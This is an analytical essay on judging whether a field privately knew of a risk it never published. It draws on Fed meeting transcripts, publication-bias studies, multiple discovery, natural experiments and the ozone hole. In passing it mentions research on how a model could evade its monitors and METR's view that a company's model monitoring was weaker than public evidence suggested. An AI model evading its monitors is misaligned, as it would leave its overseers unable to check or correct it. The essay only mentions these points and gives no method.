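A researcher can raise p by searching records of private discussion, where people mention things they would not publish. The best test case is the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, meets eight times a year. Five years after each meeting, the Fed releases a transcript of about 200 pages. Anyone can now compare what officials said in private before the 2008 financial crisis with what the Fed published at the time.

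Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking*, counted terms in the transcripts of every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times per meeting, and words related to growth nearly as often. Until 2007, members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), collateralised debt obligations (which repackage slices of many loans) or credit default swaps (which insure lenders against default).

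The committee had noticed the danger, though those counts don't show it. In June 2005 it held a long discussion of housing, beginning with five staff reports. One economist warned that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20%, while another thought sound fundamentals could explain the prices. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said his supervision staff saw "an accident waiting to happen" in parts of Florida. Susan Bies, a governor, pointed out that lenders were passing risky loans on to investors, which made it hard for supervisors to fault the lenders. Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed wondered about untested credit instruments. Several members nevertheless said the presentations had reassured them, and by the end of the second day Bies was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

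Bies returned to the subject in December 2006, warning that many repackaged mortgages carried more risk than investors had been focusing on. Other members thought that the trouble in housing and car making would not spread. Ben Bernanke, by then chairman, noted that the troubled sectors made up only about 15% of the economy.

Golub and colleagues conclude that Fed officials knew about the developments that led to the crisis, but that there was never enough concern to hold the committee's attention. This refutes the claim that nobody at the Fed had noticed risky mortgages. It is less clear whether anyone had realized that falling house prices could bring down the financial system through derivatives (contracts, such as credit default swaps, whose value depends on other assets). Even the members who worried about the new instruments don't seem to have considered a collapse on that scale.

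Some people near the committee came closer to anticipating the crisis. In a 2005 Chicago Fed working paper, Robert Bliss and George Kaufman identified how derivatives could endanger the whole financial system. Raghuram Rajan, whom Bezemer left off his list of forecasters, gave his 2005 warning at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole. Bernanke later recalled that officials knew house prices were high but nobody anticipated a run on the financial system. His account is therefore about right for the committee, but too sweeping if applied to the Fed as a whole.

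#### What a search of public documents would have found

The Fed published roughly 1,200 to 1,500 documents a year in this period. Golub and colleagues found that only two to four a year in 2002–2004, and five to seven a year in 2005–2006, dealt with subprime mortgages or the repackaging of loans. A careful search would therefore have found some signs of awareness, including 2005 speeches in which Bies and Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, acknowledged dangers in the financial system. But it would not have revealed that the committee had spent much of a meeting arguing over whether there was a housing bubble.

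The transcripts also include a case in which silence did not mean ignorance. In September 1998 the Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose borrowing and derivatives put its lenders at risk. The committee discussed the episode at length, and Governor Laurence Meyer called it important to study. After one further conference call, members mentioned the fund in only two meetings between 1999 and 2006, both times in passing, although those who had been there in 1998 still knew about it.

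Two meetings out of 64 is about 3%. If p for a single meeting is 0.03, finding no mention at that meeting multiplies the odds of unawareness by only 1.03. If each of the 64 meetings had an independent 3% chance of producing a mention, the chance of at least one mention would be 86%, and finding none would multiply the odds by about seven. A critic who has minutes from only one or two meetings can therefore conclude very little from the lack of a mention.

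Even full transcripts can be incomplete. Committee members have known since 1993 that the Fed would publish them, and the economist Calomiris (2020) writes that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. His voting figures fit that account. Fed governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Regional bank presidents, who also vote, dissented 72 times after 1993, so there was evidently still disagreement over policy.

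The people who knew most about individual banks were also usually absent. Between 1996 and 2007, senior staff from the Fed's supervision division attended only the meeting on the hedge fund, the 2005 discussion of housing and the last two meetings of 2007. In a summary of their research for VoxEU, an economics website, Golub and colleagues quote Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, who suggested in March 2008 that supervisors might attend more often. The transcripts are a good guide to what the committee knew, but the Fed's 2,500 supervisory staff may have known much more.

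### Two explanations of the same transcripts

In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) attribute the trouble to how officials interpreted what they heard. They argue that the committee made sense of events mainly through macroeconomics, the theory of how the economy behaves as a whole. This made it hard to connect home foreclosures with the securities built on mortgages, and those securities with a threat to the wider economy. Members also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively.

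*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, an earlier version of the research, uses a topic model of transcripts from 2000 to 2008, backed by close reading. Macroeconomics dominated the conversation throughout, and the issues behind the crisis were discussed separately. Members showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious meltdown was under way, even after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The close reading probably deserves more weight than the model, because the number of topics the analyst chooses can determine whether the model groups housing and derivatives together.

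Both teams find that the committee had the relevant facts but failed to act on them. They disagree about the role of economic theory. Golub and colleagues describe the committee as pragmatic. Its members rarely mentioned academic papers, and between 1996 and 2007 they never mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all available information. Theory mattered indirectly, because the staff's forecasts came from a model that included little about finance.

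Golub and colleagues put more weight on routine. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, which made it hard for them to build on each other's concerns. When Bies raised questions in September 2005 about the new markets in mortgage securities, Greenspan spoke next and asked whether to break for coffee. The committee also had to spend much of its time agreeing on an interest rate and the wording of a public statement.

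Their evidence about theory is itself an argument from silence, and p is low. By the second half of the 2000s, nearly two-thirds of top Fed officials had doctorates in economics. People who share a theory seldom need to name it, as physicists use famous ideas without citing anyone for them. The missing references are therefore weak evidence against Fligstein and colleagues. Golub and colleagues are more careful about corruption. They found no sign of it, but say this is hardly surprising in documents the public can read.

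The explanation based on macroeconomics also has a problem, because some of the clearest early warnings came from economists at the Fed. Training in economics can't have made the connections impossible to see, though it may have made a committee whose job was to set interest rates less likely to think of them.

If Golub and colleagues are right, the Fed noticed the danger but did not pursue it, whereas if Fligstein and colleagues are right, officials overlooked the danger because they never connected the facts, most of which they knew. When an AI safety organisation produces an internal memo to show that it was aware of a risk, the same question arises of whether its staff recognised the risk or only knew the relevant facts. For example, someone could note that doctors rely heavily on a diagnostic tool without recognising that this might erode the doctors' own skills.

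### Rejected proposals and unpublished studies

Few fields transcribe their meetings, but research funders keep dated grant applications, which describe work that scientists wanted to do. A rejected application is good evidence that the applicant knew of the topic, and that the reviewers did too once they had read it.

*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (Hoppe et al., 2019) analysed applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2011 to 2015. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, which the NIH funded less often than research on biological mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for over 20% of the funding gap between Black and white applicants, after allowing for differences such as the applicants' earlier achievements. A count of published papers would have shown that less of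 this research existed, but not that researchers had proposed to do it.

Funders usually keep rejected applications confidential, but Hoppe and colleagues had access through the NIH. The applications also leave out researchers who expected a refusal and never applied, which is probably common when a topic has a reputation for being unfundable.

Registers of planned studies cover a later stage, when researchers have the money and have often collected the data. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what happened to 221 survey experiments that an American programme had run for social scientists. This was possible because the programme kept a record of every experiment. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those that found no effect. Researchers had not written up roughly 65% of the studies that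 found no effect.

These figures give a rare measured value for p. Suppose a field's interest in a topic would leave no trace except one experiment with a null result. If such experiments have a 20% chance of publication, the absence of a paper multiplies the odds that the field was unaware of the topic by only 1.25. The 20% figure comes from one programme in the social sciences, where publishing a null result may be harder or easier than elsewhere. AI safety has no comparable register that covers most of its experiments.

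### Asking people what they knew

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. Alcohol researchers, for example, told interviewers that they had decided against moderate-drinking trials. Interviews can also show how people disguise a topic. In 2003 American politicians questioned the value of NIH grants on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use. Joanna Kempner, one of the sociologists behind the earlier interviews, later surveyed 82 researchers whose grants had been attacked and interviewed 30. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), she reports that about half had begun removing potentially controversial words from their grant applications and a quarter had dropped whole topics.

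A keyword count of papers or grants will miss researchers who removed the words but still study the same subject under a blander name, so the field will seem to have lost interest in a topic that its researchers still study. The survey's percentages may also be too high for the whole group, because researchers who felt badly treated may have been more willing to answer.

A worse problem with interviews about the distant past is that learning what happened later can change what people remember having thought. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, then asked them afterwards to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a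 safety researcher who now reads about deskilling every week may sincerely remember having worried about it in 2018, even if they hadn't.

An interviewer can reduce this bias by asking which risks people discussed in 2018 before naming any, and by asking for an email or slide from the time. Including an invented risk among the risks named also helps. Suppose 40% of interviewees say they knew about deskilling in 2018, and 25% say they knew about the invented risk. The formula for correcting a search also works here, with a specificity of 0.75. If everyone who knew about deskilling says so, the corrected share is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (1 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.20. The correction works only if the invented risk sounds about as familiar as the real one.

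### Secrecy in AI research

Knowledge in AI safety goes unpublished for unusually many reasons. Researchers exchange drafts in shared documents and talk at closed workshops. Companies protect commercial secrets. Some researchers also withhold ideas they consider dangerous, such as a technique that would make AI systems more capable or a way around a safeguard. Concern about such knowledge, known as an "information hazard", helps to explain the secrecy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

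A public report can leave out much of what people inside a company know. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers of the public version see the estimate without much of the basis for it.

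METR had published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Examples withheld from the public version of the review led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than public evidence suggested. Both reports show that p can be low even for matters a company is studying closely. Neither is about a neglected topic, so they don't show that companies privately understand the risks they are accused of overlooking.

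The value of p also depends on the topic. A safety researcher who discovers how a model could evade its monitors has good reason to keep quiet, so p might be 0.2. Publishing the observation that translators lose skills when they rely on AI has no obvious danger, so p might be 0.8. Silence would then multiply the odds of unawareness by 5, compared with 1.25 in the first case. Both values of p are guesses, but p is probably higher for the second topic. The defence that "we knew but it was too dangerous to publish" is plausible for some topics but hard to believe for deskilling, addiction or poor performance in African languages.

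Commercial secrecy is a more plausible explanation for those topics. A company can see how long people use its chatbot and how often they come back, and evidence of addiction would be bad for business. Sometimes outsiders find out what a company knew only through the courts. In the 1990s, American lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents showing that they had understood the harms of smoking far better than they admitted in public.

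### What proof to ask for

It is easy to say "we knew already." The claim protects the reputations of the people accused of overlooking the topic and of their funders, and it takes credit away from the outsider. If 95% of groups that knew about a risk would say so when challenged, and 60% of groups that didn't know would say the same out of pride or faulty memory, then the claim multiplies the odds that a group knew by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6.

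A statement is more convincing when it could harm the person making it. A company that admits it knew its product was addictive may be helping the people who are suing it. A research group accused of missing a topic takes no such risk by saying it knew about the topic, and it has a strong incentive to remember having more foresight than it did.

It seems reasonable, then, to put the burden of proof on whoever claims the private knowledge, and to ask for a record that meets these conditions:

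- Someone other than its author can confirm the date, which falls before the outsider's statement.
- It states the risk itself, not just facts from which a reader could now infer it.
- Its author belonged to the field under the definition that the critic used for the count.
- A neutral reader can see the surrounding documents, including any that dismiss the risk.

The last condition guards against selective quotation. A company with millions of internal messages probably has one that mentions almost any given risk, but that message alone would not show that more than one employee knew about the risk. To establish that, the neutral reader would have to check who received the message, what they replied, and whether the subject came up again.

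Genuine secrets make this harder but don't excuse a lack of evidence. An organisation could let an outside evaluator read the file and report only whether it mentions the risk and from what date, much as METR reported conclusions from evidence it couldn't print. Researchers can also prove when they had an idea without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of elasticity as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later. The modern equivalent is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal what the document says, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and check that it matches. Researchers should have to reveal every document for which they published a code, because otherwise they could publish codes for many contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

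Without such a record, the claim is unproven but could still be true. Barkley Rosser's early warnings about housing may have been exactly as he described them even while the archive was sealed.

Outsiders also have unpublished knowledge. The Eticas Foundation knew for six years that a child-welfare system was in practice detecting poverty, and civil society groups have case files that nobody has turned into a paper. If a laboratory's internal memo counts as evidence of awareness, so does a case worker's report. This standard is fair in principle but tends to favour the laboratory, because its servers keep every message, while a small organisation that loses its funding may also lose its files. Silence from a small organisation is therefore weaker evidence that it did not know. A critic can partly compensate by looking for copies kept by others, such as complaints to a regulator, letters to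 a ministry or recordings of local radio interviews.

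## Estimating what would have happened without the outside researchers

Suppose an outsider described a risk in 2019 that nobody in the field had mentioned before, even in private. Someone else might have described the same risk in 2020, so to judge how much the outsider mattered, a critic has to estimate how soon others would have found it. A broader claim, that a field missed topics because of who belongs to it, requires an estimate of what a field with different members would have studied. The two estimates can lead to different conclusions, since a field might be almost certain to discover any given risk eventually, yet spend decades on other topics because its members find those more interesting.

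### Multiple discovery

*Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) argued that science depends much less on particular people than it seems to. Merton used "singleton" for a discovery made by only one person and "multiple" for one made independently by several. He thought singletons were the odd cases, whereas most people regard multiples as odd coincidences. In a passage quoted by *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was the English scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again without having seen his work.

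Many findings seem to have only one discoverer. Merton replied, in the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, that others would have made these discoveries too if someone had not got there first. Scientists worry about priority because they know that rivals may be close behind, and a rival who reads the published result has little reason to finish the same work. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately. If Darwin had published ten years earlier, Wallace would probably have read the theory in a book, and it would now seem to have had only one discoverer.

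This reply makes the theory hard to test. If a finding made twice supports the theory, and a finding made once is taken to have stopped others from making it later, no historical record can count against the theory. Secret findings provide a fairer test because they can't stop anyone else from making the same finding. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption that the agency kept secret until 1997. Three researchers in the United States invented essentially the same method about four years after Cocks, in 1977.

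Individual cases of independent discovery don't show how common it is. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 cases, and others have added to it since. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists prove only that independent discovery is possible, because their compilers didn't survey all ideas and count how many had more than one discoverer.

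In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples among more than 40 million articles. Later authors often cite a breakthrough paper instead of the older work it improves on, so Li and colleagues counted papers as multiples if they had independently displaced the same older reference. They found that breakthroughs typically come as multiples, which supports Merton. But a few breakthroughs had far more independent discoverers than a simple model of chance predicts, so a high average could hide many findings that hardly anyone else was close to making.

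Two papers can displace the same reference without saying the same thing, since they might improve on the older work in different ways. Critics of Merton often make a similar objection to the famous cases of multiple discovery. According to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), they argue that some cases fit the label much better than others when historians look closely. Backpropagation, for example, had more independent discoverers as a mathematical procedure than as a way to train neural networks.

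Describing a finding more broadly increases the number of people who can be said to have made it, so each of them seems to matter less. For example, many people must have said that automation erodes skills, but far fewer could have measured how much worse doctors become at reading scans after a year of working with AI.

### How far ahead the outsider was

A simple model turns the idea of a lead into numbers. Let r be the rate per year at which other people would make the finding if they had not heard of it. If r stays constant, the chance that nobody makes it within t years is exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. It follows that:

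chance that someone else makes the finding within t years = 1 − exp(−rt)

average lead = 1 / r years

Suppose 40 people are working on closely related problems, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of making the finding. Then r, the expected number of findings per year, is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2, and the outsider's average lead is 1/r, or five years. If only four people are working on such problems, r falls to 0.02 and the average lead grows to 50 years.

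| r | Average lead | Chance that someone else finds it within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 2% | 10% | 18% |

If a critic shows that few people were working anywhere near a topic, that is also some reason to think that others would have taken a long time to reach it without the outsider.

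The same model can allow for rediscoveries that the field would have ignored. If others would make the finding at a rate of 0.2 per year, but only one in four of these rediscoveries would get the field's attention, the effective rate is 0.05 per year. The outsider's average lead is then 20 years instead of five, provided that the field listened to the outsider.

r is very hard to estimate. Once the outsider publishes, other people hear of the finding and can no longer make it independently, so we usually can't observe when they would have made it. Secret findings avoid this problem, but a single case gives only a very imprecise estimate. From the four years between Cocks and the American researchers, the best estimate of r is 1/4 per year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 0.92. The average lead could therefore be anything from 13 months to 158 years.

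Averaging the rediscovery rate r across many cases can mislead because findings differ so much. Suppose that half of all findings have an r of 1 and the other half an r of 0.02. The average lead is then 25.5 years, and the chance of rediscovery within ten years is 59%. Using the average r of 0.51 would instead suggest a lead of about two years and a 99% chance of rediscovery within ten. The long tail that Li and colleagues found suggests that real findings vary in this way.

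The years before the outsider's statement also help to estimate r, because the outsider had not yet forestalled anyone. If people could have made the finding at any time in the previous ten years and none did, the rule of three puts r below about 0.3, which means an average lead of at least 3.3 years. This works only if the finding was about as easy to make throughout that time. It would have been hard to notice that people become emotionally dependent on chatbots before many people used them, and much easier afterwards. When new data or a new technology appears, r can jump, and ten earlier years without the finding are then little evidence of how soon the next person would have noticed.

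The best evidence about r in a particular case is usually what other people were doing at the time. A rival's draft, grant application or unanalysed data can show that somebody else was close, as when other groups already held measurements of low ozone over Antarctica. If a search of such records finds nobody, the lead was probably longer, though somebody may have been close without leaving a record that the search could find.

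### When a leading scientist dies

No one can rerun history without the outside researchers, so economists use deaths and wars as natural experiments. These events have removed researchers for reasons that had little to do with their topics.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used PubMed's related-articles tool to define a small subfield around each paper that these scientists had published as laboratory heads in their last five years of life. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had each lost an eminent scientist.

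For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. These papers had appeared in the same journal and year as the deceased scientists' papers, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the scientists were of similar age. They compared how output changed in the two groups of subfields after the death. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the two groups share, such as the general growth of medical publishing.

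After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the second group is much larger, its gains made up for the loss within five years. The extra papers were also unusually influential. The second group's output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while its output in the bottom quarter did not rise.

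Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central topics, but the increase was only in papers that cited none of the subfield's own literature. If the star's death had just let other people make the same discoveries a little later, the newcomers would probably have drawn on more of the same sources. It seems more likely that the subfield changed direction, although we can't tell from references whether the star would eventually have made the same findings.

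The stars don't seem to have kept newcomers out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and three edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost the most eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Newcomers also seemed to enter less readily where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

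These results support the idea that a field's leading figures affect which ideas enter it, but they are weaker evidence about people outside the hubs. Azoulay and colleagues could trace the careers only of American medical faculty and people with NIH grants, so the newcomers they could identify came from outside a subfield but were still part of American medicine. They also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. AI safety is much smaller than the life sciences, and companies do much of its work.

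### When war divided science

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when scientists lost contact with colleagues in a group of countries. The First World War divided most of the scientific world between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for several years.

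In 160 leading journals, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war held up. Scientists who were refusing to cite the enemy would presumably have stopped citing those older papers too, so Iaria and colleagues conclude that the scientists mostly didn't know about the newer work. A similar comparison could help in other disputes about ignored research where access was cut off at a known date.

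The titles of the two camps' new papers also became less similar, even excluding chemistry, the science most involved in weapons. This suggests that scientists' choice of topics depends partly on what they read.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university positions by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research with those that had relied on the best domestic research. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to top research went to work from the enemy camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 33% relative to the biologists'. The relative loss for fields that depended on the enemy camp was still present in 1930, and it remained when they allowed for war deaths and excluded chemists.

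Researchers who lose access to a body of work don't necessarily produce a substitute for it, even in 15 years. The deaths of star scientists had a different effect, probably because their papers remained available for others to build on.

However, the war mostly shows the effect of losing contact with a hub. Before 1914, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Losing access to the most cited 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. Iaria and colleagues identified the best research by counting citations over almost a century, so they would have missed work that everyone continued to overlook. Their 33% therefore can't be used to estimate what AI safety loses by not reading little-known work from Nairobi or São Paulo.

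### Who studies which topics

Other researchers have asked whether a field with different members would choose different subjects. In *Intersectional inequalities in science* (2022), Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues examined 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 whose first authors worked in the United States. They inferred gender from first names and estimated race from census data on surnames. If 70% of Americans with a given surname were Black and 30% white, an article by someone with that name counted as 0.7 of an article by a Black author and 0.3 of an article by a white author. They used topic models to sort the papers in health and the social sciences by subject.

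Black authors wrote more often than others about racial discrimination and health disparities, Latino authors about immigration and political identity, and women about gender-based violence, nursing and pregnancy. White authors were spread more evenly across topics, partly because they made up most of the sample. Surnames are a rough guide to race, especially for Black and white Americans, who share many of them, so the differences between groups are probably larger than they appear.

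Patents show a similar pattern. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted over the decades and across research areas, so it doesn't arise only because women choose specialties such as gynaecology. In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning adds that even among inventors working on a specific condition, such as the heart rhythm disorder atrial flutter, women were more likely to address women's needs.

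Neither study shows why people chose their topics. They may have acted on personal experience, or they may have been steered by funders and supervisors who thought certain subjects suited them. The reason matters for predictions because an interest that comes from experience is more likely to last after a change of workplace than one that comes from an employer.

### Reweighting a field

Reweighting estimates what a field would have published with a different mix of members. The researcher measures the share of each group's output devoted to a topic, then recalculates the field's output with different group sizes, assuming each group's interests stay the same.

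Suppose authors in hubs write 90% of a field's papers and devote 1% of them to a topic, while authors elsewhere write the other 10% and devote 5% to it. The topic's share of the field is:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.4%

If the groups' shares were 70% and 30% instead, it would be:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% = 2.2%

In a field of 10,000 papers, the number on the topic would rise by 57%, from 140 to 220, but the topic would still be a small part of the field.

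Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that if US researchers over the previous 40 years had matched the population in the 2010 census, there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health. They call this scenario coarse. It assumes, for example, that researchers publish at a constant rate throughout their careers, and it applies the 2010 census to decades when the population was different.

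For patents, The Conversation reports that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500 (12%) more inventions focused on women. A rough check gives a similar figure: if women made up a tenth of inventors and were 35% more likely than men to work on women's health, raising their share to half would increase such inventions by about 13.5%. The 12% therefore adds little evidence beyond the 35%, because it is mostly the same difference applied to a field with more women.

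All these estimates assume that newcomers keep their interests after they join. In the example, an extra 20% of the field's authors come from outside the hubs. If those newcomers move halfway towards the hubs' priorities and give the topic 3% of their papers instead of 5%, the topic's share rises only to 1.8%. If they adopt the hubs' priorities completely, the share stays at 1.4%.

Some researchers probably move away from topics they would otherwise study. Students often work on problems their supervisors choose, and fellowships favour applicants whose plans fit the funder's agenda. The NIH funded fewer of the community studies that Black applicants tended to propose, so applicants had a career incentive to propose something else. Kempner found that political attacks can also push researchers away from a topic.

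The people already in a field may also differ from those who would join later. If authors outside the hubs got into AI safety by writing about local harms, they will write about those harms more than later recruits would. Reweighting would then overstate the effect of recruiting more widely. But it could also understate the effect, because newcomers may interest their colleagues in the topic. If hub authors raised their share from 1% to 1.5% as a result, the total in the example would be 2.55% instead of 2.2%.

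### Whose new ideas others take up

More papers on a topic don't guarantee that the rest of the field will read them. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used a topic model to extract the main concepts from each thesis, recorded when a pair of concepts first appeared together, and counted how often later theses used each new pair. For example, one student was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys", which mattered because researchers trace the virus to other primates.

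Women and non-white students introduced more new pairs of concepts than men and white students, but later authors used each of their pairs less often. For women, this was partly because they tended to connect concepts from more distant areas, which others seldom adopt. Introducing new pairs also helped their careers less. Among students with a typical number of new pairs, those whose gender was in the minority in their discipline were 3.5% less likely than the majority to become research faculty. Among students with many new pairs, the gap was 9.5%.

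The measure has limits. A new pair of concepts may be trivial, and about half of the pairs never appeared again. With 345,000 theses in the analysis of uptake, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the finding that minorities' ideas spread less may reflect only a small gap. Hofstra and colleagues also can't tell whether later authors ignored an idea or judged it unhelpful.

Still, the result shows a weakness in reweighting, which predicts how many papers people would write but not how many of those papers others would read. Recruiting more outsiders could double the number of papers on a neglected topic without changing what the rest of the field knows about it.

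### Applying these methods to AI safety

The main counts of AI safety research don't estimate how soon the field would have found a risk without the person who raised it, or what a field with different members would have studied.

Reweighting would be the easiest method to try because it needs little more than a table of topics by authors' location, though missing affiliations would make that table unreliable. A researcher would also need career histories, since someone who trained in Lagos and now works in Oxford may have brought interests from Nigeria. People who moved to a hub are especially useful because a researcher can compare what they wrote about before and after the move. If their topics hardly change, the main assumption behind reweighting becomes more believable.

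Training programmes could provide a stronger test. Many have more good applicants than places, and their application forms often ask what people want to study. A researcher could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed, and check several years later who had kept to their original topic. The programme would have to share its rejected applications, and both groups would have to be large. Suppose 20% of the rejected applicants still work on a given topic, compared with 12% of those who got in. That difference could easily be due to chance with 100 people in each group, but almost certainly not with 500.

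Natural experiments are harder to find. One candidate is the November 2022 collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a major new funder of AI safety projects, along with the cryptocurrency company behind it. A researcher could compare topics that had depended on the fund with topics that other donors supported. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed what nearly everyone in the field worked on. The comparison would be convincing only if ChatGPT affected both sets of topics about equally, but topics close to language models probably gained much more than the rest.

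To estimate r, a researcher could list risks without regard to who raised them, find the earliest dated statement of each, and look for later statements by people who had not heard of the earlier one. If 60 out of 100 risks had a second independent statement within two years, the model would give an r of about 0.46 and an average lead of just over two years. Forestalling would make that estimate too low. Counting a statement as independent just because it lacks a citation would make it too high. That mistake would be easy to make because forum posts and conversations leave few traces, so the researcher would need to ask the later authors what they had read, preferably within months of publication, while they still had their notes.

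## The Antarctic ozone hole, examined with every kind of evidence

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is a good case for trying these methods together, because the three groups involved left dated papers, letters and recollections. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. By the early 1980s most specialists expected a loss of about 1% per decade, starting at a height of around 40 km, and hardly anyone thought to look for it over Antarctica in spring.

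According to the usual story, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey discovered the ozone hole and published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985. Ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply each spring since the late 1970s, and UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* puts the layer in 1984 at about two-thirds of its earlier thickness. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had missed the loss. The usual answer is that NASA's software had rejected the low readings as errors, and that NASA found them only when it rechecked its data after the British paper.

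The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that he told this story repeatedly before trying to find a reference for it. The story had spread quickly, and Hayashida's *南極オゾンホールの発見* ("The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole", 1987) gave much the same version in a Japanese meteorological journal less than two years after the *Nature* paper.

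### Who reported the loss first

The meteorologist Shigeru Chubachi spent 1982 at Syowa, Japan's Antarctic station. He wanted to measure ozone all year, using moonlight in the months when the Sun was too low. Chubachi (1990), in *南極オゾンホールとの出会い* ("Encounter with the Antarctic ozone hole"), recalls readings of around 300 Dobson units in late August. (At ground-level pressure, 300 units of ozone would form a layer 3 mm thick.) On 4 September the reading dropped to 230. In October it sometimes fell to about 210, then returned to normal at the end of the month.

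Chubachi and a colleague checked the instrument and found no fault. Back in Japan, Chubachi compared his figures with those from the American station at the South Pole, about 2,000 km from Syowa, and they agreed closely. Syowa's readings were low again in 1983. Chubachi told Hayashida that the October average had been about 340 units over the previous 18 years, compared with 236 in 1982 and 258 in 1983.

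In *オゾンホール発見のプライオリティについて* ("On priority in the discovery of the ozone hole"), Nemoto (1988) asked the journal's readers what Chubachi had done before the British. Chubachi replied that he had given talks in Japan in October and December 1983, shown a poster at an international ozone symposium in Greece in September 1984, and published a paper in a Japanese polar institute's series that December. His first talk was about 19 months before the *Nature* paper, and his poster was eight months before it.

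However, the two groups reported different things. In the abstract of his December 1984 paper, *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station*, Chubachi drew attention to a sudden rise in ozone, from 240 to 380 units within 34 hours, when the stratosphere warmed on 28 October 1982, but did not mention a loss. In his abstract for the Greek symposium, *A Special Ozone Observation at Syowa Station, Antarctica* (1985), he promised only "some preliminary results". Anyone searching abstracts for ozone loss would miss both papers.

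Chubachi did report the low values in the papers themselves. In his reply to Nemoto, he says he described the readings for September and October 1982 as markedly lower than those for the same months before 1980. In *南极臭氧洞的发现、研究和启示* ("The Antarctic ozone hole: discovery, research and lessons"), the Chinese meteorologist Lu (2016) considers Chubachi the first to find the hole, but adds that Chubachi concentrated on the recovery and did not discuss why ozone had been so low.

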